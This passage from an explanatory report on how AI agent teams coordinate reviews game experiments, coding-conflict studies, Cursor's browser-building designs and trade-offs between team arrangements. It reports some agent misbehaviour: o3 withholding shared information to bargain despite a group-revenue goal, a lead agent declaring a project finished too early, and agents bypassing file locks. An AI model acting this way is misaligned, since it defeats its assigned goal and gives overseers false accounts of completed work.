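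The researchers also tried three small changes to the normal game. When they spelled out the best strategy in the instructions, GPT-5-mini's total rose from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166. When agents earned $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's total rose from 34 to 100. Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with some public messages and the agent's own past thoughts, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low total but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average by 15%.

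Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack skill, while payments help models that withhold what others request. o3 fits this pattern, but GPT-5-mini doesn't. GPT-5-mini did about as well as o3 when software answered the requests and nearly as badly as o3 when software made them, yet the instructions helped it more than the payment did.

More capable models didn't reliably cooperate better. The correlation between the groups' results and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which chatbot's answer they prefer, was only 0.16. But with eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability could still help a great deal or do harm.

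o3's bargaining also doesn't directly contradict the prediction by Hammond and colleagues, which concerns agents that really do share a goal. An agent that is told to maximise group revenue and then holds back information to trade isn't acting on that goal. Developers can give every agent the same instruction and still get agents that behave like rivals.

### Newer models as teammates

All eight of those models came out in 2025. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including recent flagships from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 240 tasks with the same set of AI partners. Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 when it reasoned for longer. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.9. Stronger models were therefore generally better teammates. They all passed most of the basic tasks,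 but their scores dropped by 20.2 to 46.6 points when a teammate created a problem.

Other tests from 2026 show that more capable models don't always coordinate better. In *MECoBench*, where agents act in simulated physical surroundings, larger models usually did better. But larger versions of InternVL-3.5 improved when working alone on tasks that allow parallel work and got worse when they had to work in sequence with a partner. Sinishaw and colleagues likewise found that a model's size didn't predict how well its copies coordinated without communicating.

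Sending more messages does not guarantee better coordination. Of the four main models in *AgentWorld* (2026), GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, 44.1 per task, but came third with a success rate of 36%. Even with the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents had explicit descriptions of their teammates' limitations and still sent messages that the recipient could not receive.

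Mediratta and colleagues show that when two agents' changes to the same code clash, making each agent better at its own task doesn't prevent most of the failures. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of requests that call for different changes to the same code, and gave it the tests that its finished code would have to pass so it could correct its own mistakes. A single agent with both requests solved 98% of the pairs. Two agents that each had one request and its tests, and didn't know about each other, solved 38%. Across six combinations of open-weight models and agent software, the averages were 96% and 32%. The researchers chose pairs in which separate solutions clash, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary work.

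Messages helped only if agents read them in time. Agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21% to 23% before their first edit. A better model might check its messages more often, but software could also deliver them before letting the agent edit.

Developers could instead train agents together. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a 14.14% improvement from training a team in which one agent writes an answer, another checks it and a third revises it. It also lists an 18.38% gain over a single agent when one model learned to act as both planner and worker. These agents have fixed roles, so the results don't show whether training would stop equal partners from making clashing edits.

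Joint training requires identifying which agent's actions caused a team's failure, and Hammond and colleagues note that this is often unclear. Agents may also learn habits that work with the partners they trained with but not with agents from another company.

### Cursor's sequence of designs

Cursor tried several arrangements in turn on a single large project, a web browser written from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, two company posts by Lin from 2026, describe the sequence.

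| Arrangement | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Equal agents, shared file with locks | Twenty agents did the work of two or three |
| Equal agents, version checks | Agents avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, lead agent, workers and judge | Progress depended on the slowest worker |
| Lead agent that also plans, with workers | The lead agent had too many jobs |
| Planners, sub-planners and workers | A small, steady rate of errors |

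In the first design, each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when they used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting. According to the second post, output was even lower, with 20 agents producing only as much as one to three would. By Amdahl's law, 20 agents would be three times as fast as one if they could do only 70% of the work in parallel.

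Version checks removed much of the waiting, but with nobody in charge, agents made small, safe changes and left the difficult parts of the browser to someone else. This is also miscoordination, because each agent can reasonably prefer a task that won't clash with a teammate's, but the team then never finishes the hard ones.

Cursor then separated planning from doing. A planner wrote the plan, a lead agent handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This arrangement solved many of the coordination problems, but the plan was hard to change once work had started. Cursor next merged the planner into the lead agent and dropped the judge. The lead agent now had to plan, supervise, review, merge and decide when the project was finished. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself or declared the project finished too early.

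In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole project and can give parts of it to sub-planners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports to the planner that requested the task on what it did, what it found and any remaining concerns. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it and could resolve conflicts themselves.

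Even this design has to tolerate some errors. When Cursor required every change to be entirely correct, a small mistake could halt the whole project, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The company now lets small errors stand until another agent fixes them, and recommends a final clean-up before release.

Lin's account doesn't include a controlled comparison. Cursor switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 before building the teams, and kept changing both the instructions and the arrangement, so the improvement may have several causes. The final system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour, but that measures activity, not the quality of the browser, which Cursor didn't intend for outside use. The posts are more useful as a record of how each design failed.

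### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six kinds of task, using the same tools, instructions and total token budget for every arrangement. In the team arrangements, agents worked independently, reported to a lead agent, discussed the task as equals, or reported to a lead agent while also talking directly with each other.

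The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and of the best team on five of the tasks.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead agent) | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (equals) | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (equals) | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (lead agent and discussion) | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (lead agent and discussion) | −39% |

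On the sixth task, which involved typing commands to run a computer system, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, but teams with a lead agent did 19% worse.

A team of agents improved financial analysis because they could divide the work sensibly. One analysed news and regulation, another searched companies' official filings, a third studied the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used tokens without helping.

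Coordination failures, such as conflicting task assignments or misread messages, were rare in most teams. Kim and colleagues reported rates of 1.8% in teams with a lead agent and 3.2% in teams of equals, but 12.4% in teams that combined the two structures. Much of the loss in Minecraft therefore probably came from the effort spent on coordinating rather than from these failures.

Because the token budget was fixed, each member of a team had fewer tokens to work with than a single agent did. A customer willing to pay for extra tokens, as with Anthropic's research team, may therefore benefit from a team on tasks where Kim and colleagues found no gain.

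Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two sets of tasks involving software and computer commands. If this is right, teams would be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve, as the title of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* suggests: *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

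But the 45% figure is shaky. It depends on how the effect of extra agents changes with single-agent performance, and that relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors. The finding that held up best in their checks was that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well, which is little help in deciding when to add agents. Office work is also an exception, since a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and a team of equals still did slightly better.

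### How many agents

Anthropic gives similar advice to users of its coding agent. It recommends a single session for work that proceeds step by step, involves the same files or has many dependencies. For other projects, it suggests starting with three to five agents and giving each five or six tasks. The feature for running agents as a team is still experimental and off by default. One known problem is that an agent may finish a task without marking it as done, which blocks every task that depends on it.

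Larger teams can work, as Cursor's did, but each extra agent tends to add less. Kim and colleagues got the best results from seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams under a lead agent gained little beyond five agents. In the game by Yadav and colleagues, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents completed 84 tasks with ten agents and 82 with twenty, although the ideal program completed nearly twice as many with twenty as with ten.

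*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents in its software projects. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall.

### What each arrangement prevents and costs

The best evidence for changing the arrangement comes from experiments that keep the model the same. In *DPBench*, an ordering rule eliminated one model's frequent deadlocks. The coding teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested were faster when a program assigned the tasks in advance. The table compares five common arrangements.

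| Arrangement | Mainly prevents | Delay | Tokens | Single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Duplicated work | Agents wait for the planner or a slow teammate | Planning and reports | The planner |
| Exclusive ownership | Overwriting | Others wait for the owner to make a change | Few, if someone assigns it in advance | The owner of each part |
| Structured handoffs | Clashing edits and deadlock | Agents work in turn | Similar to working in parallel | Every agent in the chain |
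| Quotas | Exhaustion | Agents wait at their limit | Almost none | The software that counts use |
| Single agent | All four team failures | No parallel work | Usually the fewest | The agent |

**Central assignment** works well if the planner understands the project. Mediratta and colleagues had a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 give each of two conflicting requests to a separate subagent. This solved 58% of the pairs, nearly as many as one agent doing all the work and far more than two agents that didn't know about each other. The arrangement used 1.58 times as many tokens as the single agent. The lead agent also saw both requests before work began, an advantage that many real projects lack. A planner that misjudges the dependencies can misdirect the whole team, as happened in Geng and Neubig's runs when a manager left out an important file.

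**Exclusive ownership** stops overwriting as long as agents respect it. When Mediratta and colleagues showed each agent its partner's request and let the two talk, 85% of the pairs with conflicting requests agreed on who would edit the disputed code. Conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%, and runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The agents decided whether to name an owner, so easier tasks may explain some of that difference. The conversations also used 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent. Having a person or program assign the files beforehand avoids most of that extra use.

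Giving each file a single owner doesn't prevent conflicts between files that depend on each other. The agent that renamed a function in the earlier example could have owned the utility file and still broken its teammate's program. Two owners can also end up waiting for each other if each needs a change in the other's file.

**Structured handoffs** let the next agent build on finished work. Without any messages, two Opus 4.8 agents that worked in turn solved 54% of the conflicting pairs and used about as many tokens as two agents working at the same time. Working in turn also prevents deadlock, provided each agent releases its locks and logins before the next one starts. But it is slower. If five agents each need an hour, the job takes five hours.

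Coordination depends partly on what information one agent passes to the next. When requests conflicted, the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's work in 23% of handoffs. Letting agents see the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% across the tests, because they often mistook a predecessor's changes for errors and replaced them. A record of changes may therefore need to include the reasons for them. Cursor's reports and the forms with required fields that Reid and colleagues recommend both have room for those reasons.

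Quotas protect a shared resource even if the agents plan badly, but a fixed quota can waste capacity. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 searches an hour and each may use 100. If five agents need 150 searches each and the other five need 20 each, the team needs 850 in total, which is within the allowance. But the quota blocks 250 of those searches while 400 go unused. Software could lend unused searches to agents that need them, but it would have to predict whether the agents lending them will need them later in the hour.

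**A single agent** cannot duplicate or overwrite a teammate's work, or block a teammate. It can still repeat its own work or use up an allowance, but those are individual errors. However, it does everything in sequence, and nobody else checks the result. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent was 28 percentage points less accurate on financial analysis than the best team.

Some of these safeguards work regardless of how capable the model is. A version check rejects an outdated save from any agent, and a correctly set quota holds weak and strong agents to the same limit. Software is worse at detecting that two designs are incompatible, particularly when no test covers how they work together. Better models can help most with this problem, because an agent has to notice that a teammate's choice affects its own and change its plan in time.
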